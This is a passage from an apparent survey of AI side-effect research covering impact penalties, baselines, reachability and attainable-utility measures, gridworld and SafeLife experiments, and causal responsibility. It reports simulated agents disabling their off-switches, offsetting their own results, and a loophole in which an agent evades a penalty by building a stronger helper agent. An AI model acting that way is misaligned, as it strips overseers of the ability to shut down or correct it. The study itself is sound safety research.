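When events are partly random, there are many possible worlds without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. A well-behaved agent would neither interfere in those cases nor break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing averages can't guarantee this, because an agent could match the 10% average by catching the vase every time the person knocked it and smashing it in one in nine of the other cases.

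They would therefore compare each run with a baseline run that has the same chance events. In a simulation, a programmer can do this by reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its chance events. They write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry about the opposite mistake, in which a very exact comparison makes trivial acts look momentous. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. The AI's choice of breakfast changed who won, but it seems wrong to call that high-impact, because many other small things could have changed such a close result. Armstrong and Levinstein would count only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand, by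 comparing how probable various outcomes are with and without the AI.

The problem becomes severe in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow. An agent might change next month's weather just by moving. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for every such change will learn to do nothing, and that lowering β until the agent acts again may leave too little penalty to prevent serious damage. They too suggest comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did so.

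The better comparison probably depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone investigating a broken vase wants to know whether that vase would have broken that afternoon without the agent, so the chance events should be the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent should care about the outcomes it makes more likely, and can ignore the chance events of any one afternoon.

### Stepwise inaction and effects that arrive late

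Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares the effect of its action with what a no-op would do from the same point. In the vase example, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it also collects its reward. After that, a no-op would leave the vase safely off the belt, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving it there. Putting it back would be penalized as a new change. The agent has no reason to take the sushi either, because a no-op at any step would let the belt carry it on.

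This baseline can miss delayed effects because it compares each action only with a no-op at the same step. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still intact, so the action seems to have done little. By the time the vase hits the ground, a no-op would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. The agent is therefore never penalized for breaking it.

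*Inaction rollouts* repair much of this. A rollout is a prediction of what will happen if the agent takes only no-ops from a given state onwards. The method works in three stages:

1. Take the state that the agent's action has just produced and the state that a no-op would have produced instead.
2. From each of them, use a model of the environment to predict a future in which the agent does nothing more.
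3. Compare the two futures and charge the agent now for the difference.

The vase will break if the agent drops it but not if the agent does nothing (a no-op), so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

The designer must also choose how far ahead to compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give the step k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so that the weights add up to 1. If the vase breaks after two steps, the weights from then on add up to γ², which is 98% when γ is 0.99, so the delay barely reduces the penalty. A delay of 200 steps would reduce it to about 13% of its full size, so an agent could still cause distant harm with little penalty.

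In one simulation by Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. Their agent without rollouts disabled the switch, while their agent with rollouts left it alone. Without rollouts, disabling the switch at the first step looks almost as harmless as doing nothing, because an idle agent could still disable it one step later. If the penalty depends only on the ability to stay on, this one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. Rollouts compare with an actual shutdown, which gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in their experiments.

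However, rollouts assume that the agent does nothing after its current action, which can lead to odd predictions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and intends to land on its feet. In the rollout, it can't prepare for the landing. They suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next instead of assuming a string of no-ops.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

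Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction misses some delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default if it does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the vase is intact because nobody opened the door, so the agent has a reason to close it.

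Closing the door is also offsetting, and it is desirable. Agents that use software often need to do something similar, such as revoking a permission they granted for a single job. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for both good and bad offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend inaction since the start, and rely on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earned a reward for every step on which the vase was intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt, it would have no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

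- A reward large enough to protect the finished task might also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects that come with it.
- Many tasks have no clear moment of completion.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. They suggest separating the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the effects of steps it took along the way, which it may undo. The vase is unbroken because the agent took it off the belt, which was the task, whereas the agent opened the door only to reach the shop. This distinction seems right, but it requires a causal model of the task, and they had no general method for tasks without a definite goal.

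Naiff and Goel discuss restarting the inaction baseline at regular intervals as a compromise. An agent would then have a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse a decision from last year. It could still avoid a penalty for harm that occurs after the interval ends. For a short office job, an interval that covers the whole job seems a reasonable starting point.

### Testing the baselines

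The sushi and vase experiments by Krakovna and colleagues are early proofs of concept. The paper first appeared in 2018, and a 2019 revision added the stepwise baseline. The learner was tabular, meaning it stored a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. It trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored performance on a scale hidden from the agent, where 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the undesired behaviour, such as taking the sushi or breaking the vase.

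Each baseline was combined with three measures of distance. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* and *attainable utility* measure more broadly how the agent's options have changed.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Scored 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility | Good with every measure |
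| Inaction since the start | Close to 1 with every measure | Put the vase back in five of eight versions |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Close to 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

Some of the successes are weak evidence about the baseline. When the penalty measured the unreachability of the starting state, the agent left the sushi alone only because it could not return to that state whatever it did. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it did not affect the agent's choices. On the vase belt, the agent avoided offsetting under two penalties that used inaction since the start as the baseline, because neither penalized reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt therefore carried no penalty, and the agent had nothing to offset.

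An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so adding a penalty with a badly chosen baseline made a mostly harmless agent behave badly. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best-performing one.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five small simulations. With the starting state as its baseline, their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. With inaction since the start as the baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. Their full method, which used stepwise inaction and rollouts, passed all five tests.

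These results are good evidence that the incentives exist, but weak evidence about how often they would matter in practice. The simulations had few states, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. An evaluator of a real office agent has no such model and must estimate what colleagues, customers and other software would have done.

### When doing nothing is a disaster

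The no-op is a convenient default in a simulated room, where an agent can stand still, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail badly elsewhere. If an agent is driving along a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a penalty that counts only what the agent makes worse than the baseline would not penalize it for spilling the coffee while driving normally. A penalty that counts every difference from the baseline, good or bad, would even penalize the agent for staying on the road.

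Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent had done nothing from the start helps only in some cases. If the car began in a garage, it would still be there. But Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent took over from a human driver at full speed, doing nothing from the start would also end in a crash.

The same flaw can make agents that do office work look better than they are. Suppose an agent runs a company's payroll, and nobody would be paid if it did nothing. Against that baseline, an agent that pays everyone a week late and gets one salary in ten wrong looks like a great success.

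Sometimes it is unclear what counts as doing nothing. An agent on a phone line can stay silent, but the caller may then hang up or panic. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the no-op for a system that produces text. That is easy to define, but a customer who gets an empty reply to an urgent question might not consider it neutral.

One reply is to replace the no-op with a sensible default policy. For the car, this could be following the road. A car that keeps to its lane doesn't spill the coffee, so a spill would again count against the agent. But somebody has to work out a sensible default for every kind of task, and impact penalties were attractive largely because they seemed to avoid such work. Lindner and colleagues consider asking experts to design a safe policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible.

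Researchers also disagree about what a default is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should be safe. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause. This still leaves open what "by default" means. In the driving example, the realistic alternative to the agent is another driver rather than an empty seat, just as the realistic alternative to the payroll agent is a clerk or the old software.

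Another reply is to make handing over to a human the default action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do something close to this for language-model agents by comparing each proposed action with a cautious one, such as deferring or doing nothing. Handing over makes sense for a refund request, which a clerk can deal with an hour later, but less sense for a self-driving car halfway round a bend. The evaluator also has to estimate what the human would have done, because the effect of handing over depends on it.

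### Judging performance against a world with no agent

All the penalties so far count distance from the baseline against the agent. An evaluator can instead ask whether the agent left things better or worse than they would have been without it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define *baseline value* as the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this value is detrimental. They argue that the usual standard in reinforcement learning, the best possible performance, can't identify detrimental performance, since an agent may fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good.

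Without the agent, people would go on improving the world. In one example, the world is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, where some squares are better than others and human activity tends to move the world towards the best one. The baseline value, which is the value of this world without the agent, is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state that people had already reached, and about 3.7 from the improvements they can be expected to make later. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would achieve only 4.1. Compared with the starting state, it would have done no harm, but people would have been much better off without it.

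Using the no-agent world in this way does not encourage offsetting. The baseline value is the same whatever the agent does, so an agent gains nothing by making the real world resemble the baseline. If people prefer the vase intact, putting it back on the belt lowers the agent's performance. However, this method requires somebody to know what people value, whereas impact penalties are designed to work without that knowledge.

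An agent can fall below the baseline without causing a disaster, as Marklund and colleagues illustrate with a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure severity, they add an *orthogonal value*, roughly the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, and ask how far performance has dropped from the baseline value towards it. In the grid, the orthogonal value is 0, so the agent that froze the world would have dropped 47% of the way. That sounds high for an agent that broke nothing, though Marklund and colleagues say it isn't clear that people would see anything in so simple a world as a catastrophe.

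Baseline value is also an average over everything the designer is unsure about before the agent runs. The designer can use it to help decide whether to deploy an agent, but not to establish whether the agent made things worse on a particular day.

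## Measuring the size of the agent's effect

An evaluator who has a baseline still needs a way to measure how far the agent's result is from it. Counting writes is too crude, because deleting a file that has a backup and deleting the only copy of a file each count as one write, but the second does far more damage. Research on impact penalties offers several better measures.

As before, the penalty is β · d(s, s′), where d is the deviation of the actual state s from the baseline state s′. β is the amount of task reward the agent must gain to offset one unit of deviation.

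Suppose that breaking a vase is a deviation of 0.5 and saves the agent two steps, each worth 1. If the agent incurs the penalty once, it will walk around the vase whenever β is above 4. Suppose breaking eggs for an omelette is also a deviation of 0.5, and the omelette is worth 50. The agent will still make the omelette as long as β is below 100. Any β between 4 and 100 therefore produces the behaviour people want. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

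### Why not count every change?

The simplest deviation measure counts the differences between the two states. But every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and most of those changes don't matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the planets' orbits within a billion years. If we measured impact by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

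Counting larger objects helps only a little, because a box in the middle of a room and a box wedged in a corner both count as moved, even though people can still use only the first. The measures below therefore compare what remains possible in each state rather than how it looks.

### Unreachability and relative reachability

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

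N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the policy π. E is the average over chance events, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent can get to y in ten steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

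The *unreachability* of the baseline is then

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

A change that takes ten steps to reverse has a deviation of about 0.10. A change that nobody can reverse has a deviation of 1, the maximum, so a small irreversible change counts as much as a huge one.

*Relative reachability* takes every possible state into account, not only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

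|S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. Each term is the amount by which state x has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach contribute 0.

### Two vases

Suppose a room contains two vases and nobody can mend a broken one. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. In the table, γ is 1 and the baseline is inaction since the start, which leaves both vases whole.

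| Actual state | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Once an agent has broken one vase, unreachability adds no penalty for breaking a second, but relative reachability does. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the room after the second break with a room where only the first vase is broken. The second break reduces the number of reachable states from two to one, for a penalty of 0.25. Added to the 0.5 penalty for the first break, this gives the same total of 0.75.

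Stepwise unreachability would give a penalty of 1 for each action that breaks a vase. It would therefore penalize two clumsy moves more than one, but a single shove that broke both vases would get the same penalty as a shove that broke one.

Relative reachability compares states one by one instead of comparing the total number that are reachable. Suppose a visitor would have broken the second vase, but because of the agent only the first is broken. Two states are reachable in either case, but the deviation is still 0.25 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Swapping one object for another might leave the agent's empowerment unchanged, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the loss of the first object.

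In a room with many vases, the same formula counts each additional break for less. Each break halves the number of reachable states, so breaking *k* vases is a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.875 for three and 0.999 for ten. If the room has a hundred vases, breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues criticize unreachability for treating one broken vase and a hundred alike, but relative reachability treats ten and a hundred almost alike because it gives every state equal weight. They suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which might solve the problem but requires somebody to supply the weights.

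### The box in the corner

To test whether magnitude matters in practice, Krakovna and colleagues used Box, a level from a 2017 collection of small test worlds. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where the box can still be moved. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

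Neither push is fully reversible. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. Unreachability is 1 for both routes, so β multiplies the same number either way. Relative reachability is higher for the corner, because every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable.

On the 0-to-1 scale from the sushi and vase tests, an agent with no penalty scored 0 because it pushed the box into the corner. An agent penalized for unreachability did the same with all three baselines. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three. A poor choice of baseline can't explain unreachability's failure, so this is fairly clean evidence that the deviation measure has to reflect the size of the agent's effect.

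In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the same level to four language models released in 2025. The models had no impact penalty, and their instructions described the available actions but not the goal or the scoring. They earned between 32 and 42 points of visible reward out of a maximum of about 45. Each model's hidden score, which reflected safety, was 6 to 10 points lower than its visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao did not consider this a large gap. Without being told about the scoring, the models may also have had too little information to treat the box as important.

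### Attainable utility

Relative reachability gives the agent a reason to preserve access to states. *Attainable utility preservation*, from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, gives it a reason to preserve its ability to achieve goals. The designer picks a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent does not pursue. The penalty depends on how much an action would change the agent's prospects if it did pursue them:

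penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for the no-op, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. To remove the effect of arbitrary units, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). They multiply the result by a weight λ, which serves the same purpose as β, and subtract it from the task reward.

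For example, suppose three auxiliary goals would be worth 10, 10 and 20 after a no-op, but 10, 4 and 22 after the agent's action. The changes are 0, 6 and 2, which add up to 8. The scale is 40, so the agent loses 0.2λ.

The auxiliary goals can even be random. Turner and colleagues assigned each one an arbitrary reward for every state, with no reference to boxes, people or damage. They reason that a destructive action gets in the way of many goals. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, perhaps including the one the designer actually intended. Their agents used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. If the goals had been unrelated to one another, the agents would probably have needed an enormous number before one happened to protect the box.

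Relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of what Krakovna and colleagues call a *value-difference measure*:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x is something the agent might want to achieve, Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could achieve x from state s, and wₓ is a weight. The function f determines which differences count.

| Measure | x ranges over | Weight | Differences that count |
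|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every possible state | 1 / number of states | Losses only |
| Attainable utility | The auxiliary goals | 1 / number of goals | Losses and gains |

Unreachability fits the same formula if the agent's only possible goal is to return to the baseline. The choice in the last column is independent of the others, so a designer can also combine relative reachability with a penalty on gains, or attainable utility with a penalty on losses alone.

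### Should gains count as well as losses?

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want. They do this because, when the baseline includes shutting the agent down, a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch gains it abilities compared with the baseline and loses it none, and the penalty is zero.

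Using inaction since the start as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the off switch when penalized only for losses, but left it alone when penalized for all changes. Agents disabled the switch under the losses-only penalty with both relative reachability and attainable utility. Turner and colleagues likewise found that their agent disabled the switch once they stopped penalizing gains.

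The result depends partly on the baseline and the design of the test. Every version left the switch alone when the baseline was the starting state, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues also note that their finding does not hold in a similar test where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

The choice matters for office agents too. An agent that gives itself administrator rights on a customer database has lost nothing, so a penalty on losses would not apply. Penalizing gains would discourage this, but it has two drawbacks.

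One problem with an impact penalty is that it also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. The agent should do this, but the penalty would give it a reason not to.

The other is a loophole that Naiff and Goel describe from earlier work on agents that build other agents. The penalty depends on what the original agent can do, so that agent can avoid it by staying weak and letting its creation gain power. In the database example, the agent might create a second agent with administrator rights and leave its own rights unchanged. A penalty on losses doesn't have this loophole, since the original agent must still preserve its own abilities after building a helper.

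### Preserving future tasks

One reason to care about side effects is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure of side effects from this reason, using a bonus for future tasks. They drew each future task at random from all possible goal states and used the simulated second agent to prevent interference.

If nothing is left to chance, the bonus for each task is proportional to

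γ^max(n, n′)

Here n and n′ are the numbers of steps the real and simulated agents, respectively, would need to complete the task. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the simulated agent needs 5 steps. If the real agent needs 20, this term is about 0.82, compared with a maximum of 0.95. If the real agent needs only 2, the term is still 0.95, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the default. The shortfall from the maximum equals the loss that relative reachability would measure for that goal state, so the two methods create the same incentives in a world without chance.

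The table compares average side effects per episode. The "reversibility" agent received a bonus only for being able to return to the starting state.

| Test | No bonus | Reversibility | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, estimated by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

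Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reversibility agent lost its bonus whatever it did and had no incentive to treat the boxes carefully. The exact method avoided every side effect but could not handle a third box. The neural network could handle three boxes but caused about one side effect per episode, so making the method practical reduced its reliability even in these tiny worlds.

### The SafeLife experiments

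*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and warned that impact measures needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it, and the disturbance can spread.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked places in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green cells stood in for the vases and did not affect the task reward. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the world had evolved naturally.

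SafeLife has billions of possible states, so learning 30 random goals defined over all of them was out of the question. The team used a single auxiliary goal and trained the agent in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
2. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward each action would allow the agent to collect.
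3. For most of the remaining steps, usually 3.9 million, the agent practised the real task while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison below is with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
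| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The team also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent did well at avoiding side effects in the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random, although it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where they did, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Counting changes from the starting state can therefore be a reasonable shortcut, but only when the environment doesn't change on its own.

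These experiments were the best evidence of their time that a general penalty could work outside toy worlds. But the researchers chose their settings on the first task and, in the main comparison, tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although one version still reduced them considerably when every episode used a new level.

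It is also unclear why the method worked. Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the small worlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked better than four or eight. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They suspected that the penalty might also have helped the agent learn its task, which would account for the higher rewards. The results are therefore good evidence that this training method works, but weaker evidence that attainable utility measures what people care about.

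### States that nobody can list or see

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. A database of 1,000 customer records, each either right or wrong, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states, but somebody then has to decide which states are representative.

Attainable utility does not use pairs of states, but it still requires good estimates of what the agent could achieve. The SafeLife agent took 1.1 million steps before its first penalized step. An agent can practise this much in a game, but nobody would let it do so on live customer accounts. Methods that use rollouts also need a model of what happens after the agent stops.

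An agent also rarely sees the whole state. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that this limits existing impact measures to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. He proposes regulating how long a sequence of actions an agent may take autonomously, since its actions are easier to observe than their effects. This is much easier to apply, but it measures how much freedom an agent had rather than what the agent did with that freedom, since a hundred harmless edits make a longer sequence than one disastrous deletion.

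*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps attainable utility but replaces the true state with the agent's beliefs about it. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of the auxiliary goals when those beliefs change. It is one of five objectives, ranked below deferring to humans, preserving the off switch and being honest, but above the task. The proposal is theoretical, and its proofs don't specify which auxiliary goals to use.

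### Setting the price

β is hard to set because it has to convert deviation into the same units as the task reward, and there may be no value that works. In the omelette example, any β between 4 and 100 was suitable. If breaking the vase saved 60 steps instead of two, β would have to be above 120 to protect the vase but below 100 to allow the omelette.

One way to tune β is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of suitable values can be narrow, so one step down may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

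In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden score that included side effects. A designer who had such a score for a real task would have much less need for a general penalty. Krakovna and colleagues later used the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. This rule doesn't require a hidden score, but it can't guarantee that the remaining side effects are acceptable. In 2026, Overman and Bayati adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and adjusted its weight during use.

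### Which abilities are worth preserving?

Even with a perfect model and a well-chosen β, the measure can give harmful effects too little weight. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing β can't correct this, because the penalty for a kilogram of toxic waste would still equal the penalty for a kilogram of oxygen. Better auxiliary goals could correct it, but choosing them requires some of the knowledge about human values that random goals were meant to make unnecessary.

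In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how a general penalty can prevent a good deed. They based small gridworlds on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. The agent earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly, and the penalty was calculated from its ability to pursue random goals.

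In a level where an empty vat stood in the agent's way, the penalty worked as intended, raising the share of vats left intact from 4% to more than 99%. In a similar level with a person trapped in the vat, the unpenalized agent freed the person in 99% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. The penalty cut that rate to 0.3%, and adding a separate reward for helping others brought it back to almost 100%. The penalty had measured the damage to the vat correctly, but the rescue outweighed that damage only with the added reward.

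Someone evaluating an office agent could replace random goals with more sensible ones, say twenty routine jobs such as issuing a refund or restoring yesterday's version of a record, and try each job on copies of the final state and the baseline. Unlike a count of writes, this would distinguish deleting a file that has a backup from deleting the only copy. It would still miss harm that doesn't prevent any of the jobs, such as sending a customer's details to a stranger.

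Some recent methods do not try to measure change in general. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes particular actions that software can check and keeps the task reward as the main signal. It also adds credit for complying with the rules, because a penalty only discourages wrong actions. Without that credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably. Such a penalty is easier to interpret than a distance between states, but it covers only the actions that someone has listed.

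*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the impact penalty but replaces deviation with harm. The agent's utility is the outcome minus β times the rate of harm compared with a reference action. The chemical plant would then receive no penalty for releasing oxygen, but somebody first has to define harm.

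## Cause, blame and harm relative to a default action

An agent harms somebody only if it causes something, so a definition of harm needs a definition of cause. The simplest comes from a test that lawyers use, in which an act is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Comparing the real world with a world without the agent applies this test to a whole state. Difference rewards, which credit the members of a team, apply it to each member.

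### When two causes each suffice

Suppose agent B wrongly deletes a customer's account at 17:59, and a faulty cleanup job would have deleted it at 18:00. Without B, the account would still have been gone the next morning, so B's deletion isn't a but-for cause of the loss. The cleanup job isn't one either, since it found nothing to delete.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes two standard examples of this problem. In one, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have done the same. In the other, a candidate wins an election 11–0, so no single vote made a difference and none passes the test.

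The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by adding a *contingency*, a setting of some other facts. An act is a cause if the outcome depends on it under a suitable contingency. In the latest version of their definition, those other facts must stay as they really were. The test for the deleted account has three steps:

1. Pick a fact about what really happened, here that the cleanup job did not delete the account.
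2. Keep that fact fixed and remove B's deletion.
3. Check the outcome. The account survives, so B's deletion caused the loss.

The same steps make Suzy's throw a cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it would save the bottle only if Suzy's rock had missed, and it didn't.

B therefore caused the loss, even though a cleanup job would have mistakenly deleted the account by morning. The firm should still reconsider letting B delete accounts, because the next account B deletes by mistake might otherwise have survived.

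The result depends on what the evaluator includes in the model. Chockler and Halpern show that, under the original version of the definition, Billy's throw also counts as a cause if the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, because the model doesn't represent whose rock hit. A log of deletion requests can have the same gap if it doesn't record which request took effect.

### Degrees of responsibility

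The original definition also allows the contingency to differ from what happened, within limits. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Every vote in the 11–0 win is therefore a cause, just like every winning vote in a 6–5 election.

To distinguish the two elections, Chockler and Halpern define an act's *degree of responsibility* as

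1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

| Act | Changes needed (k) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A winning vote in a 6–5 election | 0 | 1 |
| A vote in an 11–0 election | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote in a 1,001–0 election | 500 | 1/501 |
| Suzy's throw | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | 0 |

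Each number reflects how close an act came to being decisive, so the numbers need not add up to 1. The six winning voters in a 6–5 election have a total responsibility of 6, while the eleven voters in an 11–0 election have a total of less than 2. This can give odd results for automated work. If a firm asks eleven copies of an agent to vote on a refund and all eleven wrongly approve it, each copy has a responsibility of 1/6. Adding more copies that make the same mistake would lower that number without making any copy more reliable.

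### Agents that respond to one another

Unlike voters in a secret ballot, agents working on the same records often react to each other's changes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied this using a standard model in which several agents act step by step and may each see only part of the state.

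In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have moved the poison too, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

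Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard's choice by requiring that the cause and its contingency together contain nothing unnecessary. That choice is unnecessary because changing where the assassin put the poison would have saved the victim by itself.

They also require that the agent have the same information when it acts in the counterfactual world. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water, and always uses the second if the water is still safe. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and so does nothing at the second. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. This is odd because the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned. With the information requirement, only the poisoning is a cause.

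This example also shows a loophole in the degree of responsibility. If the assassin would have tried only once, its responsibility is 1. If it would have tried again, the evaluator also has to change the second attempt before the death depends on the first, so its responsibility falls to 1/2. By the same rule, an agent that would have retried a forbidden deletion is less responsible than one that would have given up. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by not counting contingency changes to the agent's own acts, which makes its responsibility 1 in both cases.

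They tested the definitions in simulations of a card game called Goofspiel. In a version with 12 actions per game, Halpern and Pearl's definition violated the information requirement for at least two actions in most games, and the but-for test violated it for at least three. Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method of calculation. These results show that the choice of definition matters, but not which definition is right, because there is no independent measure of responsibility to compare them with.

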